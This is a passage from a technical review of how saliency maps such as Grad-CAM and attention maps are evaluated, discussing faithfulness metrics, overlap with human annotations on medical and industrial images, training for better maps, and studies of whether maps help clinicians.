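HalfCAM barely ranks pixels by importance, so removing its "most important" pixels does the same harm as removing its "least important" ones. Its ROAD score is 0.02 and its ARCC is below 0.06.

ARCC agreed best with the known evidence on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone. Domeniconi and colleagues prefer ARCC because ROAD uses only the map's ranking of the pixels. When they took the eighth root of every value on a map, which spreads the colour over a much larger area, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

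Only the ROAD term of ARCC, which removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, checks whether the network's answer depended on the evidence removed. The complexity term raises the score of maps that highlight less of the image. If two maps both have a coherency of 1 and a ROAD score of 0.8, but one has an average value of 0.2 and the other 0.8, their ARCC scores are 0.86 and 0.41. The second map may be perfectly faithful to a network that uses a whole landscape to recognise a beach. The synthetic shapes can't reveal this bias, because most of them are small.

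The known evidence is also open to doubt. The map counted as correct covers the whole shape, but a network might recognise a triangle by one corner. A map of just that corner would be faithful but would score lower. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

### Overlap with human annotations

For real photographs, maps are usually compared with an outline drawn by a person. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the outline, and other scores measure how much of the map lies inside it or how well the two areas match. These scores measure the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

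Jia and colleagues also worked with photographs of products such as carpets and transistors, in which people had outlined the defects. The networks had to tell good items from defective ones. The table gives results for 200 defective items.

| Network and map | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the defect (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.133 |
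| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.244 |

The map with the best overlap had the worst deletion score. Someone choosing a map by overlap would have picked the one least related to the network's answers, according to the deletion test. The same method had the best deletion score on the wafers with black fill. RISE, which did well on those wafers, did worse here than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. Each network was trained only once, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

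The low overlap scores are partly a product of the method. The researchers counted the half of each map with the highest values as highlighted, so a defect covering 5% of a photograph could reach an overlap of at most 0.10, even if the whole defect was highlighted.

### Chest X-rays and three tests

Tests that measure overlap need their own controls, especially in medical imaging, where organs are always in roughly the same place. A map that is bright in the middle of every chest X-ray will overlap with the heart whether or not the model used the heart.

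Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used such controls in *Attention Without Grounding*, an audit of vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They examined three versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B, the medical model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared these with two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps.

One test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. For the basic version of MedGemma, the attention inside the correct box had a coverage score of 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the same box shifted, 0.052 for a box placed far away and 0.048 for one of random size. The model's attention therefore favoured the correct area less than any of the three control areas.

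Another test used finer outlines on 643 X-rays. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline.

In the remaining test, which didn't rely on radiologists, the researchers covered the image one patch at a time (256 patches for most models) and recorded how much covering each patch changed the answer. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the attention map.

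| Model | Correlation of attention with effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, basic version | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, some layers retrained | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive value, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its map agrees slightly with effects that are close to zero. So each model failed at least one test.

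The results support the conclusion that attention was nearly useless for finding the important patches. The negative correlations are too weak to show that attention avoids those patches, and on another set of X-rays, the values for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears in several places.

The contrast with the classifiers is less clear than the paper suggests. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the classifiers passed all three tests, but they report classifier figures only for the finer outlines and, for one classifier, an insertion test. They don't report how well the classifiers' maps correlate with the effects of covering patches. One classifier had only 20.9% of its map inside the outlines, which is also below 22%. In the insertion test, the classifier's map scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. That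 gain of 0.024 is statistically solid but small, and the largest difference for the vision-language models was the same size.

The researchers could not extract attention from CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays. They compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on one dataset, but there was no clear difference on the other. Whether a model uses the right region can therefore depend on where the X-rays come from.

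### Training a network to have better maps

If a map highlights the wrong place, researchers can train the network until the map highlights the right one. This increases the map's overlap with the correct region almost by definition, but it may not make the map more faithful to the model.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that requires only that Grad-CAM maps be consistent, so that when an image is flipped or cropped, its map flips or shrinks to match. The training uses no tumour outlines. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with and without the consistency requirement to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 scans from 233 patients, keeping each patient's scans together when they split the data. The table shows averages over five such splits.

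| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps localised the tumours better, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the spread between the five divisions, so faithfulness may have improved or worsened slightly. The study also used only one dataset and one random seed.

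The argument is more pressing for this dataset because earlier work had shown that a network can predict the type of tumour in these scans from parts of the image outside the tumour, for example because the scans for each type tend to show different anatomy. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% with both kinds of training, but the map's highest point was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. If the network uses the surroundings, a map that moves into the tumour has become a less accurate guide to what the network uses.

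Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, report a more favourable result with a method that does use outlines. For each training image they compute the average value of the Grad-CAM map inside the object, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$. Training then minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

averaged over the images, where $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts. They tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. On pets, the overlap between the map and the animal rose from 10.8% to 67.2% for a ResNet-18.

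The headline figures for faithfulness are a deletion score 39% lower and an insertion score 35.3% higher than those of a rival method, which gets rough outlines from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Compared with ordinary training, the deletion score was only 13.6% lower and the insertion score 6.4% higher. Most of the headline gain therefore comes from using a poor baseline, since these figures imply that the rival's deletion score was about 40% worse than that of a network with no attention training.

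The gain over ordinary training was smaller, but the method probably did make the networks rely more on the object, because both the deletion and insertion scores improved. If a network had only become more sensitive to missing pixels, its deletion score would improve but its insertion score would get worse. Accuracy also rose in most cases, for instance from 80.1% to 84.1% for the ResNet on ultrasound scans, though it fell for a vision transformer on pets.

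This is consistent with Akter and colleagues, who recommend measuring overlap and faithfulness separately. Hundal and colleagues did so, and faithfulness improved far less than the sixfold rise in overlap on pets would suggest.

### Do maps help people?

A map can be faithful to the model and still not help the person looking at it. To test whether it helps, researchers can give people a task and count how often they get it right. This is better than asking people whether they like the map, which measures only its plausibility.

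*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants, who had to judge whether a model's predictions were correct. The explanations made them more inclined to trust the model even when it was wrong, and were not distinct enough to help them tell its correct predictions from its mistakes.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. They diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heatmaps.

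Some clinicians instead saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main reason to show doctors a heatmap is to help them notice when a model relies on the wrong information, and these heatmaps did not reliably do that.

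Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find and correct gender bias in their classifier of doctors and nurses. They could check what the heatmaps suggested by counting the men and women in the training images, but a clinician with one patient and one heatmap has nothing to check the heatmap against.
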